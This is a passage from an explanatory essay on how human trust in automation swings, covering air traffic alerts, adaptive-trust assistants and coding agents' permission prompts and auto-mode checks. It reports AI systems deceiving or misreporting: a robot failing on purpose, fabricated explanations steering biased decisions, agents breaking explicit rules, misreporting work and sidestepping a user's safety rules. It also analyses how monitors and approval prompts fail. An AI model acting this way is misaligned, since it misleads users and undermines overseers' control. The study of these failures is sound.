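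That last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers' main job is to watch the radar and keep aircraft separated, so the alert is a backup. They can check an alarm by looking at the aircraft instead of simply believing or ignoring it. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their work. They also mention a suggestion that some false alarms might help by making controllers more aware of the traffic.

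An earlier field study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. The FAA requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

Controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft between airports and 44% at facilities nearer to airports. These rates are not strong evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, and many were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

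Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which were correct by the computer's rules but gave the controller no useful information. This category is broader than false alerts because it also includes correct predictions of conflicts that the controller is already resolving. The estimate is therefore compatible with the 47% rate of false alerts.

A controller can reasonably ignore an alert about two aircraft that are already turning apart, so an unanswered alert does not by itself show underreliance. Evidence of a cry-wolf effect has to include true alerts that gave the controller new information and that the controller still answered late or not at all.

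A cycle is also unlikely because controllers can usually see immediately on the radar whether an alert was correct, and because alerts keep appearing even if controllers ignore them.

A comparison of five facilities could miss a modest cry-wolf effect, and it could not detect one that was equally strong everywhere. Dangerous failures to respond are rare, so a sample of several hundred alerts may contain none. Neither study followed individual controllers over time, so controllers' confidence in the alerts could have risen and fallen without affecting these results.

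### When false alarms do more damage

Later evidence suggests that controllers' resistance to false alarms depends on how unreliable the alarms are and how much attention controllers can spare. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers therefore had almost no reason to comply with the alerts, but habitually ignoring them would also mean ignoring the two that might matter.

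Laboratory results are also less encouraging than the American field records. Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which false alarms and misses both seriously harmed controllers' performance. In other experiments they describe, people responded less well to alarms as their main task became harder. Some also lost trust in several warning devices after only one failed, even though researchers had told them the devices were unconnected.

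The collision of an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet near Washington in January 2025 shows why workload matters. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, one controller was handling both helicopter and other local traffic. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a conflict alert was one of nearly half a dozen that sounded in the tower that evening. The controller told the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet but did not give the formal safety alert that investigators said was required.

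The repeated alerts are consistent with a cry-wolf effect but don't prove one. The controller did act on the conflict, and had many other aircraft to manage. AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* reports that investigators also found controllers relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The helicopter crew may have been looking at the wrong plane. A controller who believed the pilots had the jet in sight would have had a reason to discount the alert even if every earlier one had been true.

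As with the US Army and Patriot, the people at the FAA who could have changed the rules were warned of the danger before the accident but did not act. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) reports that controllers had repeatedly told the FAA that helicopters were flying too close to the jets' approach path.

Hospitals provide stronger evidence that frequent alarms can reduce compliance. In one study that Ruskin and colleagues describe, medical equipment produced 8,975 alarms during 25 heart operations, an average of 359 per operation. Manufacturers make alarms very sensitive to avoid missing an emergency, and staff often ignore them because so many need no action, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The main US hospital accreditation body has made alarm management a national safety goal. Doctors and nurses with other work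 to do may have less chance than controllers to check the situation before an alarm sounds, which could help explain the difference.

People may also switch off alarms that bother them. Ruskin and colleagues report that pilots have disabled audible warnings, and that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig kept a gas alarm silenced for a year so that false alarms would not wake them. The silenced alarm contributed to the 2010 disaster there. Silencing an alarm, unlike ignoring it, can lead to lock-in, because people no longer notice when it is right.

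## Assistants that change what they explain as trust moves

Some researchers have built assistants that estimate how much a person trusts them and adjust their explanations or warnings to suit. An air traffic conflict alert, by contrast, looks the same whether a controller trusts it too much or too little. Adjusting to trust adds a second correction to the feedback loop, on top of the one people make when they notice errors. A well-timed adjustment could damp a swing in trust, but a late one could make it larger. Three of these assistants all changed what people did, but their designers mostly measured average performance, so there is little direct evidence of their effect on swings.

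### Choosing how much a robot explains

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched 15 buildings for gunmen in each of three simulated missions. They could search a building in 3 seconds wearing light armour or 7 seconds wearing heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this.

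The robot had three levels of transparency. At the low level, it gave only its finding and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building. Extra information helps people catch the robot's mistakes but takes time to read, so Akash and colleagues designed a controller to choose the level for each building.

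The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when something important is hidden. Similarly, a doctor who can't see an infection estimates how bad it is from the patient's temperature, chooses a treatment, and revises the estimate when the temperature changes. A POMDP uses two sets of probabilities, one for how each action changes the hidden state and another for what an observer would see in each state. After every step, it updates its estimate of the hidden state, then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the steps to come. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

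| Part of the POMDP | In the search mission |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide |
| Actions | The transparency level, together with the robot's recommendation and whether its last one was right |
| Reward | Fewer seconds lost to searches and injuries, and fewer spent deciding |

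The controller can choose only the transparency level. The other two items count as actions in the model because they also affect trust and workload.

To estimate the probabilities, Akash and colleagues had 221 people complete one mission at each transparency level. They excluded 25 who had responded unusually slowly and fitted the model to the choices and response times of the other 196, assuming that the same model applied to everyone. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time.

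This makes "trust" in the model almost another name for the person's latest choice. Suppose the controller puts the chance of high trust at 90%, and the person then rejects a recommendation. The new estimate is

0.90 × 0.021 / (0.90 × 0.021 + 0.10 × 0.997) ≈ 0.16

One rejection has cut the trust estimate from 90% to 16%. But the person may have rejected the recommendation because they saw a gunman in a thermal image, and might still follow the next one. Akash and colleagues found that high transparency was usually the level most likely to move people from high trust to low, and explained that it helps people avoid following faulty recommendations. Rejecting a faulty recommendation is good calibration, but the model counts it as a loss of trust.

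Akash and colleagues tested the controller on another 197 people, using three versions that weighted correct decisions and speed differently. Among the fixed levels, high transparency produced the most accurate decisions and the slowest responses. All three adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, so a designer who cared only about correct decisions would have done better to show the thermal images every time.

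The experiment provides no evidence that the controller damps swings in trust. Akash and colleagues compared total scores for whole missions, not how trust moved from one building to the next, and the robot's accuracy never changed. The controller sometimes switched transparency rapidly between buildings, although its probabilities came from missions with fixed transparency. Akash and colleagues accept that the effect may not be negligible. If the switching unsettles people, the controller is adding a disturbance that its model leaves out.

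### Warning people only after questionable choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, used a simpler method that needs no model of hidden states. It compares P_auto, the chance that the machine will do a task correctly, with P_man, the chance that the person will do it correctly by hand:

- A person who uses the machine when P_man is higher than P_auto is trusting it too much.
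- A person who works by hand when P_auto is higher than P_man is trusting it too little.

Like Lee and Moray at the pasteurisation plant, Okamura and Yamada assume that people use the machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so they use the person's choice in place of a trust rating. A questionable choice triggers a warning, which they call a trust calibration cue, only if the person also made the same kind of choice on at least one of the previous two tasks.

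Okamura and Yamada intend the cues to free people from lock-in. A cue can do this because it does not depend on what the person has chosen to see.

In their experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a storm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%, while participants who examined the images themselves were still right about 85–90% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

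People who received no cues inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant increase. Among people who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had weaker effects, raising it to 37–42%. People who saw the message also became better than those without cues at telling potholes from clear road. Their overall accuracy in the storm was 72%, against 60% without cues, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. These results cover 116 people and exclude another 78 who flew off course and did not finish in time.

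*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, a doctoral thesis (Okamura, 2020), came closer to testing swings by changing the weather twice. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. The automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate test, people inspecting by hand were right about 80% of the time in either weather. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

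| Order of weather | Cues | First eight checkpoints | Next eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The cues made reliance change more, which was an improvement because the drone's reliability was changing too. A designer who only wanted steady reliance would have preferred the first row, where people hardly reacted to the storm. Useful damping has to remove only the swings in reliance that the drone's reliability doesn't justify.

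People in the second row returned almost exactly to where they had started, with no sign of an overshoot. However, each figure averages over eight checkpoints and 14 to 21 people, so it could hide individual swings. Okamura also tested for changes within each group, but not whether they were larger with cues than without. Even without cues, people in the third row had learned to inspect by hand much more often by the second storm. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that people's choices will settle.

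The method also depends on knowing whether the person or the machine is better at the task. That was easy in these experiments because the researchers set the drone's accuracy. In the thesis, automatic inspection was only about five percentage points better than manual inspection in good weather. An estimate off by slightly more than that would have reversed the cues, so they warned people against the better choice.

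### Arguing for an answer or casting doubt on it

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied whether an assistant argued for or against its own answer. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, each participant gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

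Srinivasan and Thomason simulated the assistant to control its errors. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Another, used only for the science questions, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Each condition had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors.

In the first experiment, the assistant behaved the same way at every level of trust. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if their last trust rating was high. The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task and the version of the assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

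These correlations are far above the 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They are good evidence that reliance rises with trust on average, but they do not mean that a trust rating predicts one person's next choice that accurately.

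In the later experiments, the assistant gave a short argument for its answer when a person's trust was 4 or lower. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The table compares decisions at those moments with decisions by people who received no explanations. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of correct AI answers that people rejected plus the share of wrong ones they accepted.

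| | Supporting argument at low trust | Reasons for doubt at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the error it targets | 13–31% (underreliance) | 10–23% (overreliance) |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

Giving the same explanation every time worked less well, and always giving supporting arguments made doctors less accurate. The adaptive approach also helped in a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of its correct answers, compared with 65% without the adaptive approach. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56%.

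Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The comparison between groups is imperfect too, because an explanation can change the trust rating that determines whether the next one appears. The moments of low trust in the two groups may therefore have involved different people or different runs of errors.

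Explanations like these could in principle damp a swing because they weaken the link between trust and reliance. A fall in trust then leads to a smaller fall in reliance, which lowers the gain of the loop. But Srinivasan and Thomason averaged over all the moments when trust was low or high, and did not measure how long trust stayed there or whether it later overshot. Participants also saw every error immediately, as in the earlier experiments with AI advisers.

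The method also pushes trust towards the middle of the scale, however much the assistant deserves. Someone who gave a nearly perfect assistant a 10 would keep receiving reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this problem and suggest that future systems check whether trust matches the assistant's trustworthiness.

### When the estimate is wrong or late

After every problem, people told Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant how much they trusted it, which is information most assistants lack. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from other information, such as how often the AI had recently been right. They tested five methods, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. F1 combines the share of real cases that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a method scores 0.5 if it finds half of the low-trust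 moments and half of its detections are wrong. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* says that adaptive explanations often depend on user profiles prepared in advance or on explicit feedback, which are hard to obtain in urgent work.

Mistaken estimates of trust could do more harm than wasting an explanation. People reject an answer when they distrust the assistant, but also when they see that the answer is wrong. An assistant that treats every rejection as distrust will argue for its answers just after someone has correctly rejected one. If it persuades people, they will accept more bad answers, and their trust may fall further when they find out.

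A correct estimate can also cause trouble if it is out of date. Suppose an assistant deserves a trust of 7 out of 10, and a failure lowers someone's trust to 3. With each further task, half of the remaining gap between actual and deserved trust closes on its own. The assistant's explanations also change trust by 40% of the gap it last measured, in the direction that should close it. The table compares the results when that measurement is current and when it is two tasks old.

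| Tasks since the failure | No explanations | Current estimate | Estimate two tasks old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

When the assistant has a current estimate of trust, its explanations speed up the recovery. When the estimate is old, the assistant does nothing until trust has already recovered to 6. It then responds to the earlier rating of 3 and adds 1.6 points to a trust level that would have reached 6.5 anyway. Trust overshoots to 8.4, and the assistant's late response to that overshoot pushes it back below 7. Trust would have recovered smoothly if the assistant had done nothing.

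The swings in this example die out. They would grow if the explanations changed trust by more than about 78% of the gap measured two tasks earlier. If the assistant used a current estimate of the gap, the limit would be 150%, so even a two-task delay cuts the limit almost in half.

The assistant and the person may also react to the same errors, some time after they happened. In the model of the payments clerk, when errors surface five days late and the gain is 0.15, the swings shrink. If an assistant responds to the same reports by warning the clerk, and its warnings add another 0.15, the combined gain is 0.30. This is just above the limit of 0.285, so the swings would grow, even though they would shrink with either reaction alone.

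Designers can't remove all of this delay, because an assistant that reacted to every choice would often be reacting to chance. Under Okamura and Yamada's rule, the assistant shows a cue only after a second questionable choice. In a later experiment with continuous flying, Okamura averaged each person's choices over 12 seconds. Such a delay matters little if trust takes minutes to recover, but could matter a lot if trust recovers in seconds.

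### Whether managing trust is manipulation

One objection to assistants designed to correct their users' trust is that they could end up serving their makers instead. An assistant that can raise a person's trust to the right level may also be able to push it higher. The company that makes the assistant may want this, since people who trust a product are likely to use it more.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that this could work. Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to an AI's recommendations and explanations on four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations showed how much each detail of a case had supposedly contributed to the AI's answer. They trained a model to predict people's decisions, then used it to find explanations that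 would steer people towards a chosen decision.

The search for new explanations began with random numbers and did not use the AI that had made the recommendation. The explanations had to appear to support the AI's recommendation, but they did not describe how the AI had reached it. One set was meant to make decisions unfair, for example by leading people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. It significantly increased unfairness on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Another set was meant to help people judge when to follow the AI, and it improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. In both cases, people found the false explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones.

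Even systems built with good aims have used deception. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a table-clearing robot that used a POMDP to estimate its partner's trust. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust trust and improve the team's results. Srinivasan and Thomason showed distrustful users a message saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help. For their supporting arguments, they had a language model write a convincing case for every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

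A planner that considers only results could learn to give bad advice. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a model in which people with low trust do the opposite of what a robot recommends. A robot that plans with this model may get the best result by recommending the wrong action to people with low trust.

Every interface influences trust, including one that never changes, but a system that learns how each person responds can influence that person more precisely. Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulative uses of their method and recommend telling people that the assistant is modelling their trust. Disclosure would let people refuse, or at least be more careful. But Li and Yin's participants did not notice false explanations that were changing their decisions, so a general notice would probably not help people spot a particular manipulation.

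A stronger safeguard is to tie the target to the system's measured reliability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that judging calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. An assistant with this target would have to lower people's trust when its performance got worse, even if they then used it less, and outsiders could check whether it did. Okamura and Yamada's rule comes closest to this, because its cues depend on whether the machine or the person is better at the task. But if the maker supplies the machine's reliability figure, it can still inflate the target, so someone else needs to measure reliability.

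A reliability target does not, however, determine which methods are acceptable. The table-clearing robot could bring its partner's trust to the right level by failing on purpose, but the partner would then misjudge which objects the robot can handle. Accurate information about a system's weaknesses avoids this problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that explaining where and why an AI might fail improves people's decisions about relying on it more than a general account of its reasoning does. People who know where an AI might fail can check the outputs most likely to be wrong, which they could not do if the assistant had only raised or lowered their overall trust.

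## Coding agents and the people who approve their actions

Coding agents write and change software and run commands on their users' computers, so a mistake can delete files or publish private ones. Many agents therefore ask for approval before they act. Users' answers are a record of what they do rather than how much trust they report, and a busy user may give hundreds in a day. The most detailed published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The published figures suggest that people check the agent's actions less as they gain experience, and do not show checking increasing again later.

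### Permission prompts and the ways around them

A permission prompt shows the next action the agent wants to take, such as running a command or changing a file, and the agent waits for the user to approve or reject it. Users who don't want to answer every prompt have four alternatives, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

- They can write a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking.
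- They can put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. This takes effort to set up, and tasks that need the internet break the isolation.
- They can switch the prompts off.
- They can use auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks any it judges dangerous.

By the summer of 2026, many users had found ways to avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which lets an agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default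 on most of its individual and team plans.

Even attentive users can find prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of these cases. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 cases, and the prompts were uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever commands the file contains.

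### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

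That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are as well protected as new ones. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A destructive command can also finish before anyone has time to stop it.

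Some of the move towards automatic approval may reflect well-calibrated trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with several coding agents and found that breakdowns that led developers to object or correct the agent became less common over time. However, a growing share of these breakdowns involved agents breaking developers' explicit rules or misreporting their own work. A developer who has stopped watching closely could easily miss either.

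These improvements make the comparison by experience harder to interpret. Everyone in Anthropic's data on automatic approval had signed up after 19 September 2025, so they tended to be using better models as they gained experience. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must also have averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

### One dangerous command among many

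By August, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people review prompts. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. To measure how well people review, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

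Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The figures Anthropic published imply the following overlap:

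| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, the testers would have stopped only six that the check allowed. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed about five out of six even early on, so the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not track anyone's attention over a session.

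The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test concerned their answers to prompts. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, shortly before making it the default. These limitations make the exact gap between people and the automated check uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all 75 percentage points.

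People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action rejected about 60% of those seven. They were also selective, as 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

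Several differences could explain why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and people saw only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were inappropriate, so people were often reminded that the assistant could overstep. In ordinary coding, someone may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one.

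Asking people to set rules in advance did not help. Participants in another group chose whether the assistant should always take actions such as spending money or deleting something, never take them, or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the inappropriate actions the assistant asked about. They blocked fewer inappropriate actions than people who were asked to approve every action, but the two groups' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably.

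### Tiredness, habit and trust

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts after seeing too many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard this fatigue as a central weakness of asking people to approve each action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so that each prompt about a routine action leaves less for a dangerous one.

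Fatigue can look like growing trust, because both lead to more approvals. But a tired person will probably check more carefully after a night's rest, even if the agent has made no mistakes, while someone who has come to trust the agent will probably keep checking little until they discover an error. Fatigue could therefore produce daily swings in reliance, with careful checking in the morning and little by the end of the day. These swings would not come from the feedback loop between trust and failures, so their timing would follow the working day, however long errors took to surface.

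Developers describe both fatigue and trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all seemed similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another, with three hours to finish a piece of work, said they would not read anything and would just test the result.

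Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines more than a settled preference. A permission system that learned from such approvals could wrongly treat them as consent and request approval even less often.

In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with how rarely Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command, though the two groups worked in different conditions. People may not notice how quickly they approve routine requests, or may remember the few they read carefully.

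Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Reading the finished code may not reveal that an agent deleted a database.

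Approving an action without reading it closely is not always overreliance, because some commands are familiar and harmless. But Wu and colleagues found no sign in the survey that developers compensated for giving agents more autonomy. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards.

### Why the figures show a drift, and what they could miss

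These figures look like a drift towards less checking. Automatic approval becomes more common with experience, the testers' detection rate falls as sessions get longer, and many developers say they have become less careful. A cycle would also need a return to closer checking, followed by another decline.

One of Anthropic's measures, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible explanations for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Either could have shortened the longest turns without anyone trusting the agent less.

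The drift could also arise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 answer every prompt. If 50 of those 80 get tired of the prompts and stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve everything, and the share has risen from 20% to 40%. The surveys also leave out people who quit, since Wu and colleagues included only current users of coding agents.

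Overall usage figures can hide a cycle in individual users' trust. Someone who abandons an agent after it destroys their work has swung to complete disuse, but drops out of the figures. Someone who goes back to approving every command for a month is still counted, but a few such people would hardly change the average for a large population. No published figures compare users' permission settings before and after an agent harms their work, although Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions and could make the comparison.

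The closest evidence comes from public complaints. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents that users of three coding agents reported on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. None of the users described noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 cases they noticed only after the damage. One user wrote safety rules that took effect only when the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent used a different method, and a corrupted file reached the project's version history and backups before anyone noticed.

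Such delays can let reliance overshoot, as it did for the payments clerk. But Yan chose incidents with detailed reports, so we cannot tell from them how often errors surface late. The incidents do show that a user can rely too heavily on a safeguard without trusting the agent much. In 17 of the 30 cases, a control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. A user who finds this out may rewrite the rules and keep using the agent as before.

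Hearing about other people's incidents does not seem to make developers much more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness; people who are comfortable with agents may hear more about them. But one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Developers who lose their own work could react much more strongly than either study measured.

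Differences between developers also suggest fairly settled habits. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. This could be because each developer settles at their own level of checking, but a single survey would show a similar pattern if developers were at different points in a slow swing in trust.

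### Who decides in auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user no longer approves most actions individually. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a special check. A separate AI model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, and judges whether the user's instructions cover them. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

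The return to manual approval does not depend on the user's trust, so it can bring back someone who has stopped paying attention. Prompts also appear when there is some evidence of a problem, which might make them easier to take seriously. But a dangerous action that the model wrongly allows does not count towards either limit, and the user would see no sign of the mistake until its effects appeared. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of its agent overstepping, the check missed 17%.

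Evidence from real use favours auto mode, with some reservations. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that could seriously affect live systems.

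Auto mode changes the feedback loop mainly by showing users less. Gusto, one of the companies using it, reports that the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions. In the rest, users see no evidence of whether the check is working, much as an air traffic controller sees nothing when a conflict alert stays silent. They have to rely on that silence, and their trust in it may go untested for months.

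### Losing the skill to supervise

People who check less may also become worse at checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person has to follow what it is doing, understand the work well enough to spot an error, and know how to take over. People develop and keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does for them. As agents become more capable, their supervisors get less practice, and the remaining failures become rarer and harder to recognise.

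The argument goes back to industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

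Bainbridge also described how lost skill could lead to oscillation. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice: "If he takes over he may set the process into oscillation." Here the temperature or flow swings, not the operator's trust. But the operator may then struggle to tell whether a fault or their own poor control is causing the swings, which makes it harder to judge the automation fairly.

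Skill loss would add a slower feedback loop to the one between trust and reliance. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes a month, and a developer who reviews all its work catches six. A year later, the developer is out of practice and catches only three. The agent now seems to make half as many mistakes, although it hasn't changed. If the developer responds by checking less, they get even less practice and catch even fewer mistakes.

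This slower loop pushes reliance in one direction, so by itself it would produce drift or lock-in rather than a cycle. Its effect on the faster loop is less clear. A developer who notices fewer errors has less reason to correct their reliance, which lowers that loop's gain. But the errors they miss may appear much later, as failures in finished software, and that longer delay makes overshoot more likely.

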